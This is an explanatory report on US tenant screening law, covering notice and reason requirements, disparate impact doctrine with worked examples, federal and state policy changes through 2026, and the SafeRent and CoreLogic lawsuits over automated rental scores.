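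Congress gave job applicants earlier warning. When a background check company reports public records that are likely to hurt someone's chances of a job, it must either tell that person at the time and name the employer, or maintain strict procedures to keep the records complete and up to date. An employer must also give the applicant a copy of the report before refusing them because of it. If landlords had to do the same, the applicant in the example could have shown, while the apartment was still empty, that the eviction was not hers. Landlords would probably object to the delay, since an empty apartment earns no rent, but two or three days would be enough to catch an obvious mismatch.

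### How often applicants learn anything

The best evidence on missing notices comes from people who help renters. *Digital Denials* (Wu, Nelson and Kuehnhoff, 2023) reports on a survey the National Consumer Law Center conducted in April 2023, which drew 253 responses from lawyers, advocates and housing counsellors in 35 states and Washington, D.C. Asked how often private landlords gave adverse action notices, 14% said never, 34% rarely and 34% only sometimes. Subsidised housing providers did better, with 18% of respondents saying they rarely or never gave notices.

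These are the respondents' impressions, not a count of refusals. Renters usually go to a lawyer or counsellor when something has gone wrong, so the respondents see the worst cases. But that doesn't easily explain the gap between private and subsidised housing, because the same people answered both questions.

The respondents had also seen many errors hinder rental applications. Some 47% had seen an eviction record on the wrong person's report, and 76% had seen one with a missing or incorrect outcome. These are shares of respondents who had ever seen the problem, so they don't measure how many reports contain it. When a renter disputed an entry during an application, respondents most commonly reported seeing the landlord ignore the dispute and reject the renter (86%).

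TechEquity's surveys asked renters to name the company that screened them. In the California sample, 3% could, and the share stayed the same when TechEquity added 1,200 renters in Georgia and North Carolina. This suggests that few renters could start a dispute without a notice in front of them. It does not show how often landlords break the notice rules, since a landlord who accepts an applicant on ordinary terms owes no notice, and people forget names. TechEquity describes the Georgia and North Carolina samples as modest and calls for further research.

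Applicants to government programmes don't always get reasons either. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *2025 National Renter Survey* found that a quarter of renters who were refused housing assistance were never told why.

Landlords who skip the notice face limited legal risk. Under section 1681m, a landlord that can show it had reasonable procedures for complying is not liable for a lapse. Congress also amended the section in 2003 to bar private lawsuits over violations, and most courts have applied the bar to the whole section, including the adverse action notice. An applicant can sue a screening company for withholding sources, as Kelly and Bey did, but generally cannot sue a landlord under the FCRA for sending no notice. That leaves enforcement to public agencies, which would first have to learn that the landlord had sent no notice.

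### Reasons, as lenders give them

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, these must be the principal reasons, and the lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score. An ordinary lease application is not generally an application for credit, so landlords have no matching duty.

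Suppose a company's formula gives an applicant 560, below the cut-off of 600, mainly because of an unpaid phone bill and a short rental history. A lender would have to disclose both reasons. A landlord using a tenant score only has to name the screening company, which can then send the applicant the records without the score. The applicant could guess the reasons from the file, but might spend months paying off the wrong debt.

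Lenders often don't know how a credit score works either. The FCRA therefore requires the company that supplies the score to include the "key factors", the reasons that lowered that person's score, in order of importance. Mortgage lenders must then pass the score and the factors on to the applicant. The same arrangement would suit tenant scores, since the screening company can see which facts lowered the score and the landlord is already writing to the applicant. Screening companies might object that this would expose their formulas, but credit scoring companies supply key factors without publishing theirs.

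HUD's 2024 guidance asked landlords to send refused applicants specific reasons, but it was not binding, and its standing has been doubtful since 2025. Colorado is instead trying a statute that creates a new notice for people who receive an adverse outcome from an automated decision system.

Giving applicants reasons would help reveal discrimination as well as errors. TechEquity describes a hypothetical formula that rates a single mother with a young son as more likely to damage the property. Even if every fact in her file is correct, the FHA prohibits landlords from refusing people because they have children. If neither she nor the landlord learns what lowered her score, neither has any reason to suspect discrimination.

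## How a neutral screening rule can discriminate

A landlord can violate the FHA intentionally or unintentionally. Intentional discrimination covers more than openly racist refusals. In its 2024 tenant screening guidance, HUD included using a protected trait, or a proxy for one, as a screening criterion, even when software makes the choice, and making exceptions to a rule for white applicants but not for similar Black applicants. A landlord who adopts a sweeping rule against criminal records to avoid having "too many" Black tenants discriminates intentionally, even if the rule admits some Black applicants and rejects some white ones.

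Suppose another landlord has the same rule, but only because the screening company offered it as a default. This landlord has no bad motive, yet it turns away just as many Black applicants. Disparate impact covers this situation, and a three-step test then determines whether the rule is lawful.

### The three-step test

HUD set out the test in a 2013 regulation, 24 C.F.R. 100.500. NCLC's *New Guidance Suggests Remedies for Tenant Screening Practices*, a summary by the National Consumer Law Center, gives the steps as HUD applied them to tenant screening:

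1. The plaintiff must show that a practice causes, or predictably will cause, a disproportionate effect on a protected group, or that it creates or reinforces segregation.
2. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, non-discriminatory interest.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

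Every landlord has a legitimate interest in tenants who pay the rent, so disputes over whether a screening rule is justified are usually about whether it identifies those tenants. HUD considered a screening criterion necessary only if it was well tailored to predict behaviour that matters in a tenancy. By that standard, it would be hard to justify a rule that treats a ten-year-old shoplifting conviction like a recent arson conviction, or one that counts an eviction case the tenant won.

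HUD wrote that it was "unaware of any studies" showing that credit scores, which are designed for lenders, accurately predict a successful tenancy. It pointed out that many households in financial trouble pay their rent before other debts, and that doing so generally does not raise their credit scores. It also discouraged landlords from using credit information when a government programme, such as housing vouchers, guarantees much of the rent.

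Credit scores may predict missed rent even though HUD knows of no studies showing that they do. Screening companies may have private tests, and NCLC asked whether any company had published data showing that its model works. But the defendant has to prove necessity, so the lack of a study hurts the landlord or the screening company, not the applicant.

Bad records can also make a screening rule harder to justify. HUD took the view that a practice prohibited by another law could not be necessary under the FHA. On that view, a company that matches records to applicants so loosely that it violates the FCRA would have trouble defending the resulting refusals as necessary. HUD cited a large study in which 22% of eviction records were ambiguous about the outcome or misrepresented the tenant's history.

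### What the Supreme Court decided in 2015

The FHA does not mention disparate impact, but the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that it allows disparate-impact claims. An advocacy group had sued a Texas agency over the tax credits it gave to housing projects, alleging that the agency kept the region segregated by giving too many credits to projects in mostly minority inner-city areas and too few to projects in mostly white suburbs.

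The Court held that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims under the FHA. Calkins and Walz write in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, an article for the National Apartment Association, that the Court relied on the similarity between the FHA's wording and that of older employment laws, which already allowed such claims. The Court also thought the doctrine helped expose "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus" that would be hard to prove directly.

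The Court also set limits. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that there must be a strong causal connection between the challenged policy and the unequal effect. The plaintiff has to identify a particular policy and show that it produced the gap. A low number of Black tenants in a building proves little by itself, because rents, location or advertising may explain who applied. For a screening rule, the natural comparison is among applicants who went through the same screening.

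This is a different question from whether the screening company or the landlord brought about a refusal, which decided the Connecticut case.

### A worked example

Suppose a large landlord accepts all applicants with a tenant score of 600 or more and refuses the rest. Over several years, 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply. The landlord accepts 800 from group A and 500 from group B. Group B's acceptance rate is about 0.63 times group A's (0.5 ÷ 0.8), and its refusal rate is 2.5 times group A's (0.5 ÷ 0.2).

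The regulation sets no threshold for the ratio. Employment guidelines from 1978 used four-fifths, or 0.8, as a rule of thumb, and 0.63 is well below it. The landlord replies that the score works, since only 8% of accepted tenants miss rent. The plaintiff's expert then tests two changes, a lower cut-off and a formula that ignores old debts unrelated to rent, such as unpaid medical bills.

| Rule | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Ratio | Accepted tenants who miss rent |
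|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula, cut-off 600 | 800 | 500 | 0.63 | 104 of 1,300 (8%) |
| Original formula, cut-off 560 | 880 | 650 | 0.74 | 153 of 1,530 (10%) |
| Formula without the old debts, cut-off 600 | 800 | 650 | 0.81 | 116 of 1,450 (8%) |

Both changes let in 150 more people from group B. The lower cut-off also lets in people who are more likely to miss rent. With 100 apartments to fill, the landlord would expect ten tenants to miss rent instead of eight, so it can argue that the lower cut-off does not serve its interest as well. Dropping the old debts keeps the rate of missed rent at 8%, since 12 of the 150 additional tenants miss rent. The debts were keeping people out without helping to predict who would pay, so the plaintiff has a strong case that dropping them is a less discriminatory alternative.

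Even the best rule in the table leaves a gap of 15 percentage points, half the original 30. If nobody can find a rule that does better, and the landlord can show that this one is necessary, the gap is lawful. Some of it may come from income differences that the formula did not cause.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) treats this sorting of causes as the central task. A disparity can come from the outcome the designers chose to predict, the inputs they supplied, a formula that uses those inputs poorly, or real average differences between the groups. The choice of outcome matters especially in tenant screening. A formula trained to predict eviction filings will partly learn which landlords are quick to file, and if those landlords mostly house people from group B, it will give group B worse scores because of its landlords' habits.

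### Who holds the evidence

The plaintiff has to prove two of the three steps but starts with almost none of the evidence.

| What someone must prove | Who must prove it | What the landlord has | What the screening company has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal effect | Plaintiff | Acceptances and refusals, including any recommendations it overrode | Results for everyone it screened, across many landlords |
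| Necessity | Defendant | The business reason; its own tenants' payment records | The way it built the formula, and any tests of its predictions |
| A less discriminatory alternative | Plaintiff | The cut-off, and other settings it could have chosen | The formula, and pooled data on which to rerun it |

A single landlord may have too few applicants to show an effect. Suppose a landlord has ten applicants from each group and accepts eight from group A and five from group B, the same percentages as in the example. If group membership made no difference and 13 of the 20 got apartments, group A would still get eight or more of them by chance over one time in six. The same gap across a screening company's whole customer base would be hard to attribute to chance. But if neither the landlord nor the company recorded applicants' race, an expert might have to estimate it from names and addresses.

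At the justification stage, a landlord who bought a score without knowing the formula can explain why they want reliable tenants but not why the score identifies them. HUD recommended that companies using complex models prefer ones people can interpret, partly because a defendant may be unable to justify a model nobody understands. HUD also thought that landlords should set their own criteria instead of buying an off-the-shelf product, and that disclaimers generally cannot shield a company from liability under the Act.

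A less discriminatory alternative is probably the hardest thing to prove from outside the company. Kleinberg and colleagues say that reading the code is not enough, because nobody can tell what a screening formula will do without running it. They argue that software could make discrimination easier to prove than it is with human decision-makers, who may lie or not know their own reasons, because an expert can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the answer changes. This only works if the company has kept the formula and the training data and a court can make it hand them over. Kleinberg and colleagues would make such record-keeping a legal duty.

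Missing data is another obstacle. A landlord knows whether its tenants paid, but not whether the people it refused would have paid, so it has no evidence about the 150 extra tenants in the example. A screening company may have some, because another customer with a lower cut-off may have accepted similar people.

Disparate impact cases are expensive. The National Consumer Law Center expects plaintiffs to need data, statistics and probably an expert witness just to establish the unequal effect. Plaintiffs who win can recover damages, including for emotional distress, and their lawyers' fees, but only at the end of the case.

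### The argument against the doctrine

The main objection to disparate impact liability is that it pushes firms to think about race. HUD (2026) made this argument most fully in August, in a proposal about organisations that receive federal money. An organisation may be liable for a disparity it does not know about, so it has to analyse its results by race. Once it finds a gap, the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit is to adjust decisions until the gap closes, which means treating people differently because of race. HUD argued that the law then seems to require and forbid the same conduct.

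Landlords object more to the effect on ordinary business rules. In *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates*, written for the National Apartment Association, Beverly and Howard list occupancy limits, criminal background checks and policies on rent subsidies as practices that could lead to claims even when a landlord has no intent to discriminate. A landlord cannot be sure that such a rule would hold up at trial.

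Defenders of disparate impact reply that the doctrine condemns only disparities without a good reason. Fourteen state attorneys general made this case in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which describes disparate impact as a way to remove unnecessary barriers and find well-disguised intentional discrimination. The test supports them on this point. HUD (2026) wrote in January that its rules had "imposed a presumption of unlawful discrimination" whenever outcomes varied between groups, but the same notice describes the regulation as allowing a practice that has a legally sufficient justification. The plaintiff must also first prove that the practice caused the variation.

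The worry about race is harder to dismiss. In the worked example, the landlord could drop old debts from the formula for everyone, and no applicant would gain or lose points for belonging to a group. But someone had to count the results by group to discover that the change was worth making. People disagree about whether that amounts to weighing race, though it is far from a quota.

Some remedies go further and use race directly. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of college applications in which teachers' bias weakens recommendation letters for one racial group. The best correction may be to include each applicant's race in the formula so that it can learn to discount those letters. This could make predictions more accurate, but it is much closer to what the critics object to, and anti-discrimination law is usually meant to prevent it.

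A landlord with three apartments cannot test a scoring formula. The screening company could test it once for thousands of customers, which is a reason to make the company responsible for testing. HUD recommended that screening companies monitor their own products for discriminatory effects.

### Federal policy since 2025

In 2020 HUD revised the test in its 2013 regulation to reflect its reading of *Inclusive Communities*, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new version before it took effect. HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023.

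In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to review their rules. HUD responded in January 2026 by proposing to delete section 100.500. It argued that courts should work out the standard, because case law had moved on and because the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of statutes. It did not argue that the FHA excludes disparate impact claims. HUD allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60, saying the change affected nobody's rights. A coalition of 24 attorneys general opposed the proposal, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Joins Coalition Opposing Rollback of Crucial Fair Housing Regulations* (2026).

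The August supplement would remove disparate impact from HUD's rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Justice Department removed it from its own Title VI rules in December 2025. HUD reopened comments for 60 days, until about 9 October, but only on the Title VI changes. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the three-step test apparently remains in the regulation.

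It is less clear whether HUD has withdrawn the 2024 tenant screening guidance. Calkins and Walz list 2024 notices on both digital advertising and background screening among the documents HUD withdrew in September 2025. However, HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) names eight documents, including the advertising guidance issued on the same day as the screening guidance, but not the screening guidance. The screening guidance is also absent from Woll (2025), from *Fair Housing Guidance Memoranda and Documents* (a list by HUD's general counsel), and from the 13 documents that Williams lists from the July 2026 notice.

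HUD seems never to have formally withdrawn the document. But it was no longer on HUD's website, and Beverly and Howard report that the September 2025 memorandum on enforcement priorities also rescinded all guidance inconsistent with it. A landlord would be unwise to treat the document as current federal policy, though a court can still find its reasoning persuasive.

None of this repeals the FHA or overrules the 2015 decision, which only Congress or the Supreme Court can do. Calkins and Walz think that HUD and the Justice Department are very unlikely to bring new disparate impact cases but that private plaintiffs still can. HUD also acknowledges in its withdrawal notice that people can sue within two years of the discriminatory practice. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the FTC has given up disparate impact cases too.

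If HUD deletes the regulation, the most important uncertainty will be who has to prove what. Lehman expects courts to rely more on regional precedent, which would make results vary across the country and discourage lawyers from representing poor tenants. A Justice Department opinion on employment law suggests how much could change. According to Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the department argued that an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful, that a plaintiff's alternative must be equally effective, and that disparate impact doctrine reaches only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

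Although the opinion is not about housing, if a court applied its reasoning to the worked example, the formula without old debts would still count as an equally effective alternative, but the lower cut-off would not. The plaintiff would probably lose anyway, because nothing in the example suggests that the landlord or the screening company meant to exclude group B.

### State law

Many states can keep the disparate impact doctrine whatever HUD does, because they have their own fair housing laws. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that covers housing (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). They include those of California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, where renters sued SafeRent over its score. Without creating new duties, the attorneys general warn companies that their states regard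 disparate impact as existing law and that a president or federal agency cannot rewrite a statute.

New Jersey, which did not sign, has gone further by regulation. According to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026), the state finalised rules on 15 December 2025 that expressly cover disparate impact in housing, lending, employment and contracting. The rules cover practices that "actually or predictably" have a disproportionately negative effect, much like HUD's 2013 wording. In lending, at least, Illinois also preserved or strengthened disparate impact liability while an effort in Delaware stalled, according to AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a lenders' trade association.

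HUD has some influence over state enforcement because it certifies and helps fund state and local fair housing agencies. In September 2025 it threatened to decertify agencies that enforced certain state protections, and the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Joins Coalition Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* states that HUD also barred these agencies from pursuing disparate impact claims. Orrick's *Coalition of state attorneys general seek to block HUD's fair housing policy* (2026) reports that fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in California. On 9 September 2026, the Washington State Attorney General's *Washington victorious over HUD's attack on fair housing protections* announced that Washington and other states had won relief from conditions HUD tried to attach to funding.

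## Suing the company that supplies the score: Louis v. SafeRent

In *Louis v. SafeRent*, renters brought a disparate impact claim against a company that had supplied only a score. The company, SafeRent Solutions, was formerly called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, the defendant in the Connecticut case. Its tenant score, the SafeRent Score, runs from 200 to 800.

### A refusal at 324 points

Mary Louis, a security guard, applied in spring 2021 for an apartment at Granada Highlands, a complex in Malden, Massachusetts. She had a low credit score and some credit card debt, but her landlord of 17 years said she consistently paid on time. She had a housing voucher that covered about 69% of her rent. When she toured the apartment, the management company told her she should have no problem, according to The Guardian's *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024).

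In May the company, Metropolitan Management Group, emailed her that a "third party service" had denied her tenancy. In an 11-page report, SafeRent had given her a score of 324, below the 443 she needed, and recommended that Metropolitan decline her. The report did not explain how SafeRent had calculated the score.

Louis tried to appeal by sending references from two landlords that showed 16 years of rent paid early or on time, according to *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024). Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She ended up in an apartment that cost $200 more a month in a high-crime area.

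Metropolitan's email blamed SafeRent, while SafeRent's report indicated that Metropolitan had set the threshold.

Monica Douglas, who also had a voucher, applied to a different landlord, which refused her because of SafeRent's screening. She appealed with the help of a local housing group and got the apartment, so at least one landlord could go against SafeRent's recommendation.

### What the renters alleged

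Louis and Douglas sued in May 2022, together with Community Action Agency of Somerville, a non-profit that helps voucher holders find apartments. Their *Amended Complaint* (2022) alleged that the SafeRent Score drew on credit history, debts unrelated to renting, bankruptcies and past evictions, but ignored vouchers.

A voucher changes the landlord's risk because the housing authority pays its share directly to the landlord. In Massachusetts in 2021, the average voucher holder paid $423 a month towards rent and utilities, and the authority paid $1,159, or at least 73% of what the landlord could expect to receive. If the tenant loses her job, the authority can pay more. A formula that leaves out the voucher treats her as if she had to pay the full $1,582 herself.

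The renters also argued that credit card debt is a weak predictor of whether someone will pay rent. In a Federal Reserve study they cited, 45% of people who expected to leave at least one bill unpaid would skip a credit card payment, and 23% would skip the rent or mortgage. But these debts lower some groups' scores more than others'. In October 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

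The renters sued under two laws because the FHA does not protect voucher holders as such. They claimed discrimination against Black and Hispanic applicants under the FHA. Massachusetts law also prohibits discrimination by source of income, so they could also bring a claim on behalf of voucher holders of every race.

The plaintiffs proposed less discriminatory alternatives, as the last step of the disparate impact test requires. SafeRent could stop counting debts unrelated to renting, or count them only for applicants without landlord references. Under either rule, Louis's credit card debt would not have counted against her.

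The complaint had two gaps. It contained national figures on credit but none on which applicants landlords had rejected because of the SafeRent Score. And a voucher covers most of the rent, but it doesn't protect the landlord if the tenant damages the apartment or fails to pay their own share, which was about 31% for Louis. SafeRent marketed high scorers as people who pay on time, stay longer and "treat the property with care". But the company would have had to prove that unpaid credit cards help predict any of this for voucher holders.

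Only Louis sued Metropolitan Management Group, which asked the court to dismiss her claims. Its *Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss the Amended Complaint* (2022) argued that the law allowed it to refuse applicants with poor credit. Metropolitan did not dispute the racial gap in credit scores, but said Louis had not alleged that Granada Highlands refused Black, Hispanic or voucher-holding applicants more often than others. It also argued that she had suffered no legal injury, since nobody has a right to a particular apartment.

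### How a hidden formula can displace the landlord's judgment

The renters' main argument for holding SafeRent responsible was that its secrecy left landlords with no real decision to make. SafeRent does not tell landlords how it weighs the facts about an applicant, and landlords cannot change the formula. They choose a minimum score in consultation with SafeRent, without knowing what separates a 440 from a 450. According to the renters, the score then determines the outcome of each application. SafeRent gives landlords only the result, so they also lack the records they would need to form their own view.

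The renters quoted landlords to support this. One landlord told their lawyers it did not know why SafeRent had turned applicants down, "other than their score was not high enough". Another said its leasing manager did not receive the detailed credit information. SafeRent advertised that this kind of screening would "automate human judgement". In the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Lawsuit Alleges SafeRent Solutions Violated the Fair Housing Act* (2022), Christine Webber, one of the renters' lawyers, said landlords "cannot exercise any independent judgment" about applicants.

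That goes too far. A landlord that cannot see the formula can still accept someone with a low score, as Douglas's landlord eventually did. Metropolitan had Louis's references, and it is unclear whether anything but its own policy stopped it from considering them. Some landlords also seem to have been content not to know. The landlord that did not know why applicants failed added, "We really don't need to know anything else", so it gave up its judgment by choice rather than losing it to SafeRent.

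The secrecy argument is stronger on a narrower point, that a landlord can ignore a score but cannot find out that it is low for a bad reason. If Metropolitan had known that SafeRent had left out the voucher, it could have given the score of 324 less weight. Metropolitan called the calculation "a black box" in its brief, though it was summarising the renters' allegations and reserved the right to deny them. That description helps a landlord shift blame, but it does not help the landlord justify the score at trial.

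### The ruling of July 2023

SafeRent argued that it "is not a landlord" and had no authority to make housing decisions. It scored applicants and reported the result, and landlords accepted or refused them. The Consumer Data Industry Association filed a brief supporting SafeRent.

On 9 January 2023 the Justice Department and HUD supported the renters by filing a statement of interest, a brief in which the government gives its view on a case it is not a party to. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* (2023), the departments explained what a plaintiff must allege in a disparate impact case and argued that the FHA's text and the case law support applying the Act to screening companies. Renters in a similar case today would be unlikely to get that support, since both departments have turned against disparate impact liability.

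On 26 July 2023 the court allowed most of the case to continue. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Angel Kelley (2023) rejected SafeRent's defence on two grounds.

The first was the wording of the FHA, which prohibits making housing unavailable because of race and does not limit liability to people who make housing decisions. This ground applies whether or not the formula is secret. The second was that SafeRent might have had the authority it disclaimed. The renters plausibly claimed that it "effectively controls" the outcome, because they alleged that it had sole control over the scores and that landlords relied on them to accept or refuse applicants.

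SafeRent and Metropolitan also argued that the renters had not shown that anyone's use of credit history had caused a disparity. Kelley inferred that if a lower credit score makes a refusal more likely, and Black and Hispanic people and voucher holders tend to have lower scores, then a policy that relies on credit scores will refuse them more often. Ignoring the voucher increases the risk. This prediction is reasonable, but the disparity could be slight if SafeRent gives little weight to credit or if other factors offset it. Kelley left the question of which factors drove any disparity for a later stage.

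The renters also did not have to state the weights. Kelley wrote that they could not, because SafeRent had not disclosed them, and she would not penalise the renters for their "informational disadvantage". SafeRent's secrecy therefore supported the claim that SafeRent controlled the outcome, and it excused the renters from explaining exactly how.

Judge Kelley did not require the renters to allege that landlords relied only on the score, although sole reliance made their case easier. Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a case page by one of the firms that represented the renters, describes the court as finding that they had adequately alleged sole reliance, and Louis did allege that her score was the only reason she was refused. But Kelley described the refusals as due "at least in part" to credit histories and scores, and held that the disparate impact could be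 traced to SafeRent "even if housing providers also play a role".

The Massachusetts discrimination claims survived as well. The state law lists the kinds of people and businesses it covers, but it also prohibits aiding or abetting a violation, and Kelley held that this prohibition could reach a company with a role in selecting tenants. She dismissed only the claims under the state's consumer protection law, which requires egregious conduct, because the renters had not alleged facts suggesting that SafeRent acted immorally or oppressively.

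Six days earlier, a judge in Connecticut had ruled for the same company after a trial over CrimSAFE. Kelley distinguished that case because it concerned a different product and its judge had heard evidence. No court heard the evidence on the SafeRent Score. Her ruling is a trial court's decision, so it can persuade other judges but does not bind them.

### The settlement

The two sides began settlement talks before full discovery, the stage when each must hand over evidence. SafeRent gave the renters' lawyers confidential documents on how it calculates the score. The parties reached an outline agreement in December 2023, and Kelley gave final approval on 20 November 2024.

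The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) changes what SafeRent can sell. It has three scoring models, called "affordable", "market" and "no-credit".

| Subject | What SafeRent agreed to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| "Affordable" model, which many landlords use for voucher holders | No score and no recommendation to accept or decline; the landlord receives the underlying information | SafeRent can still supply public records and credit reports |
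| "Market" and "no-credit" models | No score unless the landlord certifies that the applicant does not have a voucher | SafeRent has no general duty to investigate whether an applicant has one |
| Any other tenant score for voucher holders, whether SafeRent's own or another company's | No use until the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organisation both sides accept, has validated it | The agreement's definitions do not explain what makes a score "valid" |
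| Ordinary credit scores, such as FICO | SafeRent must name the company that supplied the score | No ban, even for voucher holders |
| Training | SafeRent must explain the models and the changes to landlords | None stated |
| Duration | Five years from the date SafeRent certifies the changes, starting no later than 12 months after signing | SafeRent can sell the score for voucher holders again afterwards |

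The parties had signed by 28 March 2024, so the five years should end by March 2030 at the latest.

The settlement's biggest weakness is its exception for credit scores. The renters had objected to using credit history to predict how voucher holders pay rent, yet a landlord can still get a voucher holder's credit score through SafeRent and refuse her because it is low. But the landlord now has to make that decision itself, with access to her records and no instruction to decline. Todd Kaplan, one of Louis's lawyers, told The Guardian that this lets a tenant say "I'm a great tenant" and makes the decision more individual. Whether it does will depend on the landlord, since one that sets a minimum credit score could refuse many of the same people.

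The validation term gives the Alliance considerable power over a screening company's product. But "valid" could mean that a score accurately predicts how voucher holders behave as tenants, that it does not disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants, or both, and a score could meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

It is also unclear whether the changes apply outside Massachusetts. The class members all applied for housing there, and Cohen Milstein describes the protection as being for the state's voucher holders. But the terms on SafeRent's practices don't mention any state, so as worded they could apply to its customers everywhere.

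SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.1 million for the renters' lawyers. The other $1.175 million also had to cover up to $20,000 for Louis and Douglas and the cost of running the settlement, which a contractor put at up to $135,000. That would leave about $1.02 million for the class. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024), SafeRent estimated the class at 3,300 to 4,200 members. If all of them had claimed, the average payment would have been about $240 to $310, less than two months of Louis's extra rent. Only people who filed valid claims shared the money, so the actual payments were probably larger.

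There is little public information about compliance. *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* (Pignato, 2025), a case summary for the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, recorded no further developments as of May 2025. The agreement requires SafeRent to certify the changes to the renters' lawyers, but its terms on those changes do not require published reports or an outside audit. An applicant whose landlord wrongly certified that she had no voucher might never know that SafeRent had scored her. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts does remain in charge of any disputes for the five years under its *Final Approval Order* (2024).

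SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, and the order bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence of liability. In *Rental Applicants Reach $2.28M Settlement Agreement for Discriminatory AI-Powered Screening Tool*, Wharry (2024) quotes a company spokesperson who said that SafeRent still believed its scores complied with the law but that litigation was "time-consuming and expensive". That is a plausible reason to settle even a strong case. The renters also had reason to settle, because they would have needed to prove a disparity from SafeRent's own data, and SafeRent did not record applicants' race or whether they had vouchers.

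The settlement did not cover Metropolitan. The renters' memorandum mentions separate talks between Metropolitan and Douglas, but "Douglas" is probably a mistake for Louis, since only Louis had sued Metropolitan.

### Would the argument work against a more careful landlord?

Many landlords use scores differently from Metropolitan, and the case against the screening company is weaker for some of them.

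Suppose the landlord sets the cut-off without any advice from the screening company. Louis has a score of 324, and another applicant, who has no rental history, debts or voucher, has a score of 500. A cut-off of 300 would accept both and a cut-off of 550 would refuse both, but no cut-off would accept Louis and refuse the other applicant. The company's formula ranks the applicants, and the landlord decides how far down the ranking to go. Choosing the cut-off makes the landlord partly responsible for the number of refusals, but it does not rebut a claim that the formula ranks voucher holders too low. Kelley's reasoning would probably still apply, since she already knew that landlords chose their own minimum scores.

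Suppose the landlord also sees Louis's records, which show that her debts are on credit cards, that she has never been evicted and that a voucher will pay most of her rent. If it refuses her anyway because of the score, it can no longer say that it had no way to judge her. The renters could not argue that the company withheld anything from the landlord except the score's weights. They could still rely on Kelley's reading of the FHA, under which a company can be liable without making the final decision, but it would be harder to show that the score caused the refusal. This situation is probably common, since most landlords in TechEquity's California survey received the underlying records.

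A landlord that overrides some scores is harder to assess. In the earlier example, with 1,000 applicants in each group and a cut-off of 600, 700 people are recommended for refusal. If the landlord overrides one in five of these recommendations, or 140, the effect depends on which applicants it chooses.

| Overrides | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
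| None | 800 | 500 | 30 |
| 40 in group A and 100 in group B, the same rate for each | 840 | 600 | 24 |
| 100 in group A and 40 in group B | 900 | 540 | 36 |
| 140 in group B | 800 | 640 | 16 |

If the landlord overrides at the same rate in both groups, the gap shrinks by only a fifth, and the rest still comes from the score. If the landlord makes exceptions mostly for group A, the gap grows by six points. The company could reasonably deny responsibility for those six points, but not for the original 30 that the score created.

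An average override rate reveals little about any one refusal. The landlord may have read all 700 files and agreed with the score on 560, in which case it made those decisions itself, or it may have looked only at the applicants who complained and followed the score for the rest. A renter would need the landlord's records to find out which, because SafeRent's spreadsheet of scores and recommendations would not show it.

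## Who causes the refusal: Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

The main question in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* was whether a company that supplies a record filter causes the refusals that follow. CoreLogic was later renamed SafeRent, and under that name it settled a Massachusetts case before any court had heard evidence of how landlords used its product. The Connecticut case went through a ten-day trial and an appeal, so the judges knew how one landlord had set up CrimSAFE, what the landlord's staff could see and why they refused an applicant.

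### A shoplifting charge

Carmen Arroyo lived at ArtSpace Windham, a Connecticut apartment building that WinnResidential managed. In July 2015 her son Mikhail suffered a brain injury in an accident and could no longer walk, talk or look after himself. A probate court made her his conservator, with legal authority to act for him. By April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home, and she asked to move from her one-bedroom apartment to a two-bedroom one where she could care for him.

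On 26 April the on-site manager typed the details of Arroyo's son into CrimSAFE. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's post-trial ruling in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), his credit result was "Accept with Conditions" and his criminal result "Record(s) Found". Below that was an instruction to verify that the records applied to him and to follow the building's own screening policies. The manager could not see the records. She told Arroyo that her son's application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note. Arroyo never received the adverse action letter.

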